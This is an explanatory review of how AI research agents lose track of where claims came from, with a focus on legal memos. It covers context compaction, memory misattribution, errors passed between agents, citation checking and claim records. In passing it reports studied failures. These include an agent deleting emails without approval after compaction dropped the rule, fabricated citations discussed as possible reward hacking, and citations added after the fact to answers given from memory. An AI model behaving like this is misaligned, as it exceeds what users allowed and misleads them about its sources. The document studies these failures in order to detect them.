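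When an agent's record outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, the agent replaces the record with a shorter version and works from that. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context compaction and notes that it happens many times in a session. A language model usually decides what to keep, so any error it makes stays in the memory permanently, as *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out. Most of the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested judged sources badly after a delay, even with the earlier conversation still in their input. After compaction, the original text is no longer in the input.

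Systems with several agents also pass information from one agent to another. In the Chinese research system that Cheng and colleagues describe, the agent that writes the final report receives the source materials as well as the subtask summaries, so it could still detect that nothing supports Case B. It could not detect this from the summaries alone.

### What a summary erases

*Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) shows how a stated fact and a guess can become identical in a note. In the experiments, models translated English customer messages into notes in other languages, and the software then deleted the messages. Spanish marks gender in words like "exhausted" (*agotado* for a man, *agotada* for a woman), so a model may pick one even if the customer never mentioned gender. Across all the languages and attributes tested, the models committed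 to one option in 52.5 per cent of notes where the message had not specified the attribute.

With the original message available, five open models recovered 90 per cent of the facts that customers had stated. With only the note, they recovered 34 per cent when answering questions, mostly because they treated the word's form as routine grammar. When they wrote a hand-over email instead, they recovered 24 per cent, and more than a third of the details they asserted were unsupported. A reader who treats all such notes alike will either repeat the guesses or discard the facts. English legal notes don't have this grammatical trap, but a reader of "capped (Case B)" must still decide whether to trust it.

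Memory that lasts between tasks can also misrecord who a claim came from. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Each pair shared a claim, which the user stated in one conversation and which came from another source in the other, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the stored memory sometimes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, for example by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

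Of the claims that the user had not made, the models on average left 74.0 per cent out of memory, kept 17.8 per cent without their source and kept 8.2 per cent with their source intact. So about two thirds of the claims they kept had lost their source. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut this share to about 12 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues then gave models a stored claim and a task that called for acting on it:

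| Memory the model received | Acted although the user had not authorised it | Acted when the user had |
|---|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The same, plus a separate authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the models saw only the claim, without its source, they acted equally often whether or not the user had authorised the action. Adding a description of the source in words helped surprisingly little. These figures concern permission to act, and the test gives no authority to anything a tool returns. That rule would be wrong for a court decision fetched from a database. The figures are therefore better evidence that memories lose their sources than of how often a legal agent would rely on an invented case.

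Hedges disappear in a similar way. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested five phrasings of a false claim that someone called Alice had administrator clearance. Two widely used memory systems stored all five as a confident, dated record. Keeping the hedge isn't always enough. When a memory began "I heard", one model still granted the access 85 per cent of the time, while another never did.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures source-monitoring errors, citing Johnson's framework. The paper attributes them to storing memories as plain text, which mixes what the agent observed with what it inferred. Its system ties every stored claim to a supporting quotation, and it scored 48 on questions about long conversations, compared with 41 for the best of five other systems. The system also searches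 its memory differently, so the quotations may not account for the whole gain.

Summarizing earlier steps can also corrupt citations to real authorities. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compressing 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length made 60 per cent of them impossible to recover, regardless of importance. Volume and page numbers are nearly arbitrary, so they can be lost this way. If the summary omits them and the draft needs a full citation, the model may supply numbers from its training, leaving a case the agent did read with a partly invented reference. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the gradual loss of rare details over repeated compressions, which leaves a generic version of events. An unusual exception to a liability cap is the sort of detail that would be lost early.

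Compaction can also remove the instructions meant to prevent these errors. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had given coding agents. Summaries kept about 81 per cent of them, but dropped prohibitions and instructions about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Do not cite a case you have not opened" is the kind of instruction that was dropped more often. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidying an inbox needed the user's approval before deleting anything. It followed this rule in all 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

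### Mistakes passed between agents

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open systems that write research reports on general topics. In these systems, a searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A judging model compared sentences from each agent with that agent's input. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input didn't support it or if it lacked the citations it needed.

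In Nvidia's AI-Q, excerpts copied from a single document were wrong 3.8 per cent of the time, summaries of several search results 62 per cent, and the researcher's notes 71 per cent. In another of the systems, summaries of a single page were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, which suggests that merging documents is a large part of the problem. Merging can't explain the whole difference, because copying leaves little room for error and the researcher ran on a much smaller model than the orchestrator.

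An agent that accurately repeats a false note makes no mistake by this test. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a searcher invented a claim and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on faithfully. Agents would pass on the Case B sentence in the same way, so every agent after the summary could do its job properly and the memo would still be wrong. *HaluMem* (2025) also finds that errors accumulate as memory systems extract facts, update them and answer from them.

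Even so, the tracing attributed 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Most of these were faulty citations rather than invented content. The tracing probably understates the earlier agents' share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If the report is missing a citation, the method can stop there and miss invented content in the underlying notes.

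When the orchestrator received the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain could be due to chance. Citation precision also rose, from 87.6 to 94.1, which is somewhat firmer evidence that using the notes made the results worse.

### Right answers, wrong reasons

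LexAgentHallu, the test set from Zhou and colleagues, covers a legal agent's whole run as well as its answer. It contains 3,414 tasks in Chinese law and defines 27 error types, of which 19 concern the law and its application to the facts and eight concern the agent's procedure. The researchers tested 18 configurations: five models in each of three agent designs, plus three sizes of a model trained for legal search. A judging model checked each run against a list of possible errors.

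Every configuration made an error in at least 89 per cent of its runs. Even among runs that answered a closed-ended question correctly, an average of 68 per cent contained a legal error and 37 per cent a procedural one. Across configurations, the share with a legal error ranged only from 61 to 78 per cent, while the share with a procedural error ranged from 7 to 85 per cent. An agent could similarly advise, correctly, that the claim for late delivery is capped, but cite the invented Case B as the reason, and the lawyer might then put that case before a court.

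Three of the procedural errors bear closely on sources:

- In a memory error, the agent forgets the user's request or an established fact, or misremembers a name, amount or date.
- In a misreading of tool output, the tool returns the right material and the agent gets it wrong. It might read only the first of five statutes, take 2018 for 2008, or rely on a search snippet without opening the full text.
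- In a quotation out of context, the words are genuine but a qualification is missing. One example quotes the rule that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, without the words "between natural persons".

None of these necessarily involves confusion about where something came from. For example, an agent that misreads 2018 as 2008 may know exactly which document it is reading. LexAgentHallu also offers little evidence about compaction, because Zhou and colleagues removed the tools for storing and fetching memories, and two of the three designs allowed at most eight or ten steps.

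The errors tend to occur together. Zhou and colleagues measure this with lift:

lift = share of runs with both errors ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

A lift of 1 means that two errors occur together as often as expected by chance. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82. The highest reported lift, 7.07, was between confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up competing legal doctrines. Zhou and colleagues infer that such errors share a cause, but the choice of tasks could produce part of the pattern. If two errors could occur only in the same 40 per cent of tasks, and were unrelated within those tasks, their lift would be 2.5. Counting errors per run also doesn't show which error came first, so it can't establish that one led to the other.

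The headline rates also need careful reading, because the researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six models had each failed it on all four attempts. This makes the questions unusually hard, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers when questions are hard. Suppose an agent knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options. It gets about 20 more right by luck, so about half of its correct answers have no sound reasoning behind them. If it knew 80 answers, only about 5 of its 85 correct answers would be lucky guesses.

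The judge agreed with legal experts on 87 per cent of decisions, so its mistakes add uncertainty. If it wrongly flagged each absent error type 5 per cent of the time, and all 19 legal types applied, it would find at least one error in 62 per cent of flawless runs. False alarms at that rate can't account for all the errors it found, because the average run triggered between 26 and 36 per cent of the legal error types that applied to it. The agents evidently made many errors, but 89 per cent is not a rate to expect in ordinary work, especially outside Chinese law.

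### What looking things up adds

An agent has a great advantage over a model that answers from its weights, because it can search for Case B and find that it isn't there. LexAgentHallu can't show how much this helps, because every agent it tested had tools.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen models with and without tools. Practising American lawyers wrote 413 research questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain. With tools, the models could search the web and a case-law database, open documents and query what they had saved. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its cited sources were verified.

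The models passed 27 per cent of questions on average with tools and 5 per cent without them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 42.9 to 8.7 per cent without tools, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest without. The comparison is imperfect because models without tools had only one reply and had to produce their links from memory. But partial credit for meeting the lawyers' criteria also fell, from 79 to 53 per cent, so bad links can't fully explain the drop. This is strong evidence that looking things up prevents more errors than the extra steps add.

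More searching did not make the models more accurate. Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5 per cent. On a question about leased trailers, Kimi made 174 calls and met every criterion but cited no authority. Across all the models, 4.3 per cent of runs met every criterion and failed only on their sources, which is about one in seven of the runs whose content was fully correct. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. As *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) notes, the standard legal benchmarks don't check whether the citations in a full research report can be trusted.

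The timing of the agent's searches also matters. Suppose each rewrite has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the words "not found, check". After the summary, the draft and the revision, the words would remain about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An agent that follows up its open questions before summarizing its notes would search for Case B every time, but one that waits until the end would do so in only about half its runs. A final search for every case the memo cites would find the problem even if the notes had lost the warning. It would not catch an unsupported claim that cites nothing, and it would catch a misdescribed real case only if the agent also reread the case.

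## How can an agent record where each claim came from?

An agent that writes "not found, check" beside Case B can lose the warning the next time it rewrites its notes. Software can preserve the warning by keeping a record for each claim outside the text that the model rewrites. The record's value depends on its evidence, which can come from tests of support (whether a passage backs the claim) or tests of use (whether the passage caused the model to make the claim). No current method reliably establishes both.

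### Links and quotations

The simplest method is to have the model attach a source link to each sentence. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Bommireddy and colleagues (2025) distinguish writing the answer and its citations in a single pass from drafting the answer first and then adding or verifying the citations.

In either design, a link alone doesn't prove that the agent used the source or that the source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test of whether linked pages supported the claims beside them. Accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Those systems are no longer current, but even at 94 per cent, about six links in a memo with 100 would not support their claims.

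Asking for citations can also lead a model to invent more of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared academic, medical and legal questions under several prompts. Legal questions had the lowest rate of fabricated citations under every prompt except the one that called for citations, where their rate rose above that of academic questions. Under that prompt, the models also gave more citations per answer to legal questions (1.94) than to academic ones (1.23).

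A real link doesn't show that the agent opened the page. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. It may have read extracts from the others in its search results. A software log can show what the agent received by storing every text that enters the context window and the time it arrived. If a document never entered the context window, the model can't have drawn on it, but the model may also have ignored a document that did.

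Software can check quotations much more strictly. *OpenResearcher* (2026) gives its agent a "find" tool that locates exact strings in an open document. A checking program can run the same search on every quotation in a draft, ignoring differences in line breaks and quotation marks, and store the position of each match. This would have exposed the false quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO*, and searching the trial transcript for each witness's name would have exposed the four nonexistent witnesses in the New Mexico appeal.

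A match between a quotation and its source proves that the words are in the source, but not that the source supports the claim. The words may come from a dissent, or the quotation may stop just before "except". A match is stronger evidence that the model used the source when the model would be very unlikely to produce the same words without it. Thirty consecutive words from a private contract, including its clause numbers, almost certainly came from the contract, but a sentence that appears in hundreds of judgments could easily have come from the model's weights.

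### Checking with a second model

Most sentences in a memo are not quotations, so they can't be matched word for word to a source. An entailment check uses a second model to test whether a claim follows from a passage. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) checks medical answers this way, one sentence at a time, using a small model trained for the task. Even a correct result shows only that the passage supports the claim, not that the agent used the passage to produce it.

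Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether entailment checks can reveal that a model answered from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, and a model that repeated the original had relied on memory. The entailment checker could not tell the two groups of answers apart. Across six models it scored between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

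Abbas and colleagues consider this failure structural because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This explains ordinary use well but doesn't fit their experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the remembered answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 citations attached to remembered answers led to a passage containing the number in the answer. Among cited answers that followed the passages, 96.5 per cent had their number in the cited passage. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

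More likely, the checker failed to detect a changed number. Three other entailment models did little better. Software should therefore compare amounts, dates and clause numbers directly and leave only the reasoning to the second model. Larger models may also accept fewer contradicted claims. In Demir and Canbaz's PARCEL test, seven of them accepted only about 4 per cent of the claims that a court decision contradicted.

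### Citations added after the fact

A model that answers from memory and then finds a passage that fits produces what Wallat and colleagues call a post-rationalized citation. The experiment with altered numbers gives one estimate of how often models answer from memory even when passages are available. The rate rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 per cent for the largest, and was 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest models cited a passage for 89 to 100 per cent of their remembered answers, about as often as for their other answers, so a missing citation is not a useful sign that an answer came from memory.

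These rates depend heavily on the size of the alteration. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its remembered answer 4.6 per cent of the time when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. Small oversights in the test can also change the rates. An early version left the true number in the passages' titles, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent after this was corrected.

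The test also detects reliance on memory only when the passage conflicts with the model's memory. In ordinary research the two usually agree, and a model might then rely on memory far more often with no change in its answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested citations with the method that Khan and Bhuyan later used in the Heath Ledger example. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer had trained to cite documents. The model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time when the researchers had chosen that passage at random, 57 per cent when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited, and 55 per cent when it was one that the model had cited for something else.

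Khan and Bhuyan found much lower rates for relevant uncited passages, and the citation format may explain part of the difference. Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the altered passage along with the others. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original as the cited source.

Khan and Bhuyan also showed that the 55 per cent figure needs care, because a passage the model has already cited for another sentence will often appear in the new answer whatever the researchers add to it. Such passages scored 100 per cent with nothing added when a citation anywhere in the answer counted. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence in question, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. They acknowledge a more charitable reading, that a model citing a passage with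 the added words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) identified the components of Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it attaches a citation. The model's decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the answer and the passage. A legal agent that relies on the same cues could cite a case because it mentions the right company, even if the court's holding doesn't support the claim.

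Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. None of the three cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one of four sets of questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The rewards did not depend on the citations, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, though they had been trained to search for their own.

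### Removing passages from the context

Context attribution tests use more directly, by removing parts of the context and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sentences and remove a random selection of them many times over. Each time, they calculate the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. They then fit a simple formula:

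log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was not, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The constant b covers what the model would do with no context. Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most scores are zero, and fewer runs are needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

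If removing clause 12.2 cuts the probability of the memo's first sentence from 0.9 to 0.01, the left side of the formula falls from 2.2 to −4.6, so the clause scores about 6.8. If removing Case A cuts the probability of the sentence about caps between businesses only from 0.9 to 0.8, Case A scores about 0.8, although it supports its sentence just as well as the clause supports the first one.

A high score is good evidence that the passage influenced the answer, but it doesn't establish that the passage supports the answer, because the model may have misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a person can use the score to find the sentence that the model misunderstood.

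A low ContextCite score is ambiguous when the model's weights already hold the same knowledge as the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the method to attribute a statement to no part of the context if it came from training. But when Trinh and colleagues trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, neither ContextCite nor three other methods (AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley) could separate passages in that set from new ones. In Abbas and colleagues' test, ContextCite scored 0.51 at detecting remembered answers, which is no better than guessing.

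More recent research mainly focuses on reducing the computation needed for attribution and tracing influence further back. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to estimate the effect of removing each passage. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the earlier turns of an agent's conversation, which could help show that a sentence in a draft began as a guess in a note. When Tokengeist uses ContextCite as its scoring method, each call takes 64 passes over the conversation. An alternative based on attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes, takes one pass.

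Abbas and colleagues also scored ten methods on the same claims, and the most precise comparisons did best:

| What the method compares | Typical score |
|---|---:|
| Predictions for the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Predictions for the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The answer's probability with single passages removed or kept | 0.59 to 0.67 |
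| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

Even the best of these methods mostly detects which answers the model could already produce without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original answers that way, yet when the passages were altered, its answers matched the altered text for 191 of those. Probes of internal states have a similar limit. Yu and colleagues' Computational Reality Monitoring, for instance, detects whether a passage was probably in the training data, which doesn't show that the model used the passage or that the passage supports the claim.

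### Models that recall less

Because it is hard to tell whether a model answered from memory, developers could try giving it less to remember. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in their training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The model could still learn grammar and patterns of reasoning, but had little chance to link facts to particular people or organisations. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

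Recall without documents almost disappeared. On one test of facts, the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 27.3 to 2.1 per cent. With a search tool, the same model did better than an ordinary one trained on the same text. On questions people typed into a search engine, it used the tool 56 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent, and its rate of unsupported answers fell from 21.5 to 13.2 per cent. It also abstained more often when it had to answer from retrieved passages.

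This training changes how often a model relies on memory, but it provides no evidence about any single claim. It would probably help most with invented authorities. If the model wrote a placeholder for a case that appeared nowhere in its input, the software would have no name to restore, leaving an obvious gap. Some names would still get through, because the software that finds them missed an estimated 10 to 13 per cent of mentions.

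It would do much less for contracts. "A liability cap covers all claims" contains no names, so a model could still learn it as the usual rule and substitute it for clause 12.2. The researchers also left numbers and dates in place, including any familiar cap amounts. A legal agent also needs some background knowledge to choose what to search for. The largest model had three billion weights, so it is unclear whether the benefits would carry over to the models lawyers use.

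### The claim record

A useful record therefore combines several kinds of evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation, source passage and the reliability of the source. A claim record can follow the same chain. The software should open one when the claim first appears in the agent's notes and fill it in as follows:

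1. **Claim text.** Copy the claim exactly, and split any sentence that makes more than one. If the agent later rewords the claim, earlier checks lapse.
2. **Source type.** Start with "generated completion". Change this to contract text, retrieved authority or inference only when the remaining steps justify it.
3. **Passage location.** Store the document, its version, the clause or paragraph and the exact words. For a court decision, also store who is speaking: the court, a dissenting judge or a party.
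4. **Premises.** For an inference, list every passage and assumption that it needs.
5. **Date and status.** For an authority, store its date, whether it is still good law and when someone last checked. For a contract, store whether it is the signed version and whether the parties amended it.
6. **Check performed.** Name the check, who or what carried it out, and the result.

Labelling each claim "generated completion" at the start prevents anyone from mistaking a missing entry for a source. The table shows finished records for the invented memo, with invented dates and paragraph numbers.

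| Claim | Source type | Passage | Premises | Date and status | Check and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Supplier's liability is limited to twelve months' fees, except for breach of clause 9 (confidentiality)." | Contract text | Clause 12.2, in full | None | Signed March 2025; no amendments on file | Software matched the words |
| "A cap on liability agreed between businesses is enforceable." | Retrieved authority | Case A, paragraph 40, the court | None | Decided 2019; still good law on 1 December 2026 | Software matched the words; a lawyer confirmed that they state the holding |
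| "A claim for late delivery is therefore capped at twelve months' fees." | Inference | Clause 12.2; Case A, paragraph 40 | The two claims above; late delivery does not breach clause 9; no other clause lifts the cap | As above | A lawyer accepted the reasoning; the last premise stays open until someone reads the whole contract |
| "Under Case B, the cap applies even if the breach was deliberate." | Generated completion | None | None | None | Search found no Case B; delete |
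| "The cap covers all claims against the Supplier." | Generated completion | None; the agent proposed clause 12.2 | None | None | Coverage check found that the exception is missing; correct |

Case B fails at the third step, before anyone has to consider the law. The software looks for the decision among the documents the agent opened, then in a legal database, and finds it in neither. If the agent had instead entered the location of Case A, the name in the claim would not match the name of the document.

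The sentence about all claims is harder to catch. The agent would probably propose it as an inference from clause 12.2. A careful entailment check should reject it if the stored passage contains the full clause, but could accept it if the passage ends just before "except". The milder sentence, which gives the cap without the exception, would probably pass even when checked against the full clause.

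### Checking for coverage

A coverage check works in the opposite direction, from the clause to the claims. The software or a second model lists every limit in clause 12.2, in the definitions it uses and in any clause that refers to it. Each claim that relies on clause 12.2 must then include those limits, or its record must explain why they don't matter. The late-delivery claim can leave out the exception because late delivery doesn't breach clause 9. The claim that the cap covers everything has no such reason to leave it out.

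The check has to cover each claim separately. The memo's first sentence mentions the confidentiality exception, so a program that searched the whole memo for it would find it there and accept the false sentence.

Singha Roy and colleagues' software for evaluating research reports includes a "skeptic agent" that could be adapted for this. It searches the cited documents for anything that qualifies, limits or contradicts a claim, while another agent collects supporting evidence. A model then scores the claim from 1 to 5 by how far it overstates the evidence. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's claims scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93 per cent.

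A skeptic agent could find contract limits that contain none of the usual signal words, such as a definition of "Capped Claims" that leaves out confidentiality. It would have to read the whole contract, not just the passages the memo relies on. It could also miss a limit or object to a harmless omission, so a lawyer would still have to review what it found.

### Is the record worth the trouble?

Logs and text matching take almost no computation, but context attribution at 64 runs per claim would take 6,400 runs for a memo with 100 claims. Many of those runs would include most of the contract in the context window. They would provide evidence of which text the agent used, but not of whether that text supports the claim. A firm could reasonably skip context attribution in daily work and apply it to a sample of memos when deciding whether to trust an agent.

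A detector that flags suspicious claims also costs the time people spend on false alarms. Abbas and colleagues calculate when flagging is worthwhile. If missing a bad claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, the share of flags that are correct must exceed:

1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false flag are equally harmful, more than half of the flags must be correct for flagging to help. The best detector tested never passed 45 per cent, so by that standard flagging did more harm than good. If a missed claim is five times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Invented authority can harm a lawyer far more than a wasted lookup, so even a mediocre detector might be useful in legal work.

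A more serious objection is that readers will trust the label and stop checking. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people saw ChatGPT's answers with no citations, one or five. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random pages from other participants' questions, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and trust was lower when they checked.

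A professional duty to check did not ensure that the lawyers in *Mata* checked adequately, though it may make lawyers more careful than these people, who chose their own questions and had little at stake. A label such as "verified" would probably make the problem worse. "Words matched; nobody has read the case" is less reassuring and makes clear that someone still needs to read it.

People may also disagree about which label is right, especially between paraphrase and inference. "The Supplier pays at most a year's fees" could count as either. The agent can largely avoid this dispute by listing each claim's premises. A paraphrase rests on one passage and a more ambitious inference on several, but in both cases someone needs to confirm that the claim follows. Only exact quotation calls for a different kind of check, because software can decide objectively whether the words match.

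Disagreement about whether an answer used a source is harder to avoid. Abbas and colleagues asked three people to judge whether 120 answers came from the passages or from memory, and any two of them agreed on only 75 to 81 per cent of the answers. Many of the disputed answers gave the number in the passage but added that it looked wrong. In a contract review, such an objection would be worth recording, because the clause may be an unusual term that the client needs to hear about.

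Either the model or the software could fill in the record. A model's own report of its source may be unreliable, because the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found may show only that a suitable document was available. A model that fills in the record after drafting can also post-rationalize the entries, as it can with citations.

Software should therefore record everything it can observe, which includes the documents the agent opened and when, where their wording matches the agent's, and whether a database lists a decision as overruled. The model still has to propose the premises of an inference, because no log contains them. These should be marked as proposals until a second model or a person checks them. For the sentence about caps between businesses, the finished record would show that the agent opened Case A before writing the sentence and that Case A contains the words, but not whether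 the model took them from Case A or from its weights.

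## How should provenance tracking be tested?

Researchers have to design tests of provenance tracking so that they know each claim's true source in advance. With a real memo, nobody could say for certain which source labels were right, because a claim record can't always show where a model's words came from.

### Claims with a known source

Provenance tracking can be tested by altering a document so that it contradicts what the model would otherwise write, as Abbas and colleagues did with numbers. If the test contract caps liability at an unusual seven months' fees, a memo that gives seven months almost certainly took the figure from the contract, while a memo that gives twelve almost certainly took it from the model's training.

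This works only if the model already gives the usual answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health. It kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five models tested answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Another model, which wasn't given the right answers, then wrote documents supporting the wrong ones. After reading documents like these, the five models usually gave the document's answer, and only about a third of their responses mentioned any conflict.

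An agent reviewing a contract should follow the document, since the parties can agree whatever cap they like. But Luo and colleagues also scored whether a reader could tell the document's content from the model's own. The models did worse on this when the document was more formal, which is a bad sign for contracts. The size of the alteration also mattered, as the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A test built on absurd terms would therefore make an agent look better than it is.

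Researchers also need to run the test without the alteration. The models in that experiment occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct. Khan and Bhuyan, who added words to passages to see whether citations would move, make the correction explicit:

effect of the added words = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | nothing added)

The correction made almost no difference for passages taken from unrelated questions, which the model cited without the added words in only 17 of 7,625 runs. But for passages the model was already citing elsewhere in its answer, the correction reduced raw rates of 79 to 90 per cent to below zero.

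Testers can also alter documents so that they know which statements an agent inferred. For example, if the contract caps liability at seven months' fees and a schedule sets the fee at £13,000 a month, a memo that puts the cap at £91,000 must have combined the two passages, because neither contains that figure.

Removing a passage and running the task again can produce text that is known to be generated completion. If neither a statute nor any description of it enters the context window, whatever the agent writes about the statute's wording comes from training. The test often can't establish whether the model used the passage in the original run.

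*CALRK-Bench* (2026) withholds statutes in this way, though for a different purpose. It has 279 questions on Korean law. In 49 of them the model receives every statute it needs, in 107 it receives only some, and in 123 it receives a statute that looks relevant but isn't the one required. The model has to choose the missing statute or answer that it needs no other. A provenance test could use the same three conditions and also ask the agent to label its sources. The researchers would have to read the agent's log, because an agent with web search might find the withheld statute.

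### New law and open training data

A model can't have learned a rule that didn't exist when its training ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions about German statutes that have changed for *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email on 20 February 2025. Section 574b of the civil code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but since then an email has been enough. A model that rejects the email is applying the old rule, and if the agent's documents contain only the new one, the old rule must have come from training.

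The opposite answer, "valid", is weaker evidence because a model can guess it without having read anything. Asking for the wording or a number that the amendment introduced is safer. Prior and colleagues found that models without documents did very badly on amendments made after their training. Supplying the version in force on the date of the facts helped greatly, while web search helped inconsistently.

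Testing on recent documents does not reliably prevent a model from answering from memory. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, chose human rights judgments published from April 2025 onwards, after noticing that models had memorised well-known ones. But GPT-5.4, the model they tested, has a knowledge cutoff at the end of August 2025, so it may have seen some of the judgments. A new decision can also repeat an old rule in wording the model has seen before.

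*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) compared models' accuracy on court decisions from before 2024 and from 2025 onwards. Every model was less accurate on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The small gap limits how much memorisation can have helped, but newer decisions may be harder for other reasons.

The answer key also needs a date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, points out that scoring old court decisions against current law measures both the model's reasoning and how much the law has changed. Drozdov and colleagues deal with this by stating in the question the date on which the answer must be correct.

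The most direct method is to search the training data itself. Developers of commercial models don't publish theirs, but a family of small models called nanochat learned from a public collection of about 97 million web documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, sorted 14,180 questions from two standard sets by whether the answer appears in that collection:

1. Search software found the 100 documents that best matched the question.
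2. A program looked for the answer's exact words in those documents.
3. A language model read 256 words on either side of each match and decided whether the passage really answered the question.

The last step matters because a document can contain "Rihanna" without answering a question about her. The step reduced the share of questions with an answer in the training data from 74 to 66 per cent in one set and from 79 to 71 per cent in the other.

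Gu and colleagues checked the remaining questions by asking a nanochat model to answer them without any documents. It answered 0.8 and 1.5 per cent correctly, compared with 20 and 11 per cent of the questions whose answers were in the collection. The sorting is therefore informative, although the model had not learned most of what it had seen. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as on those that appeared in one to five.

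When given a passage containing the answer, the same model correctly answered 74 per cent of the questions whose answers it had seen in training and 69 per cent of the others. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training adds to what a model gets from a document. Another possible explanation is that questions about widely discussed subjects are easier to answer from a passage. Sorting the questions this way also shows only that the model could have learned a particular answer in training, not that it did or that it ignored the passage.

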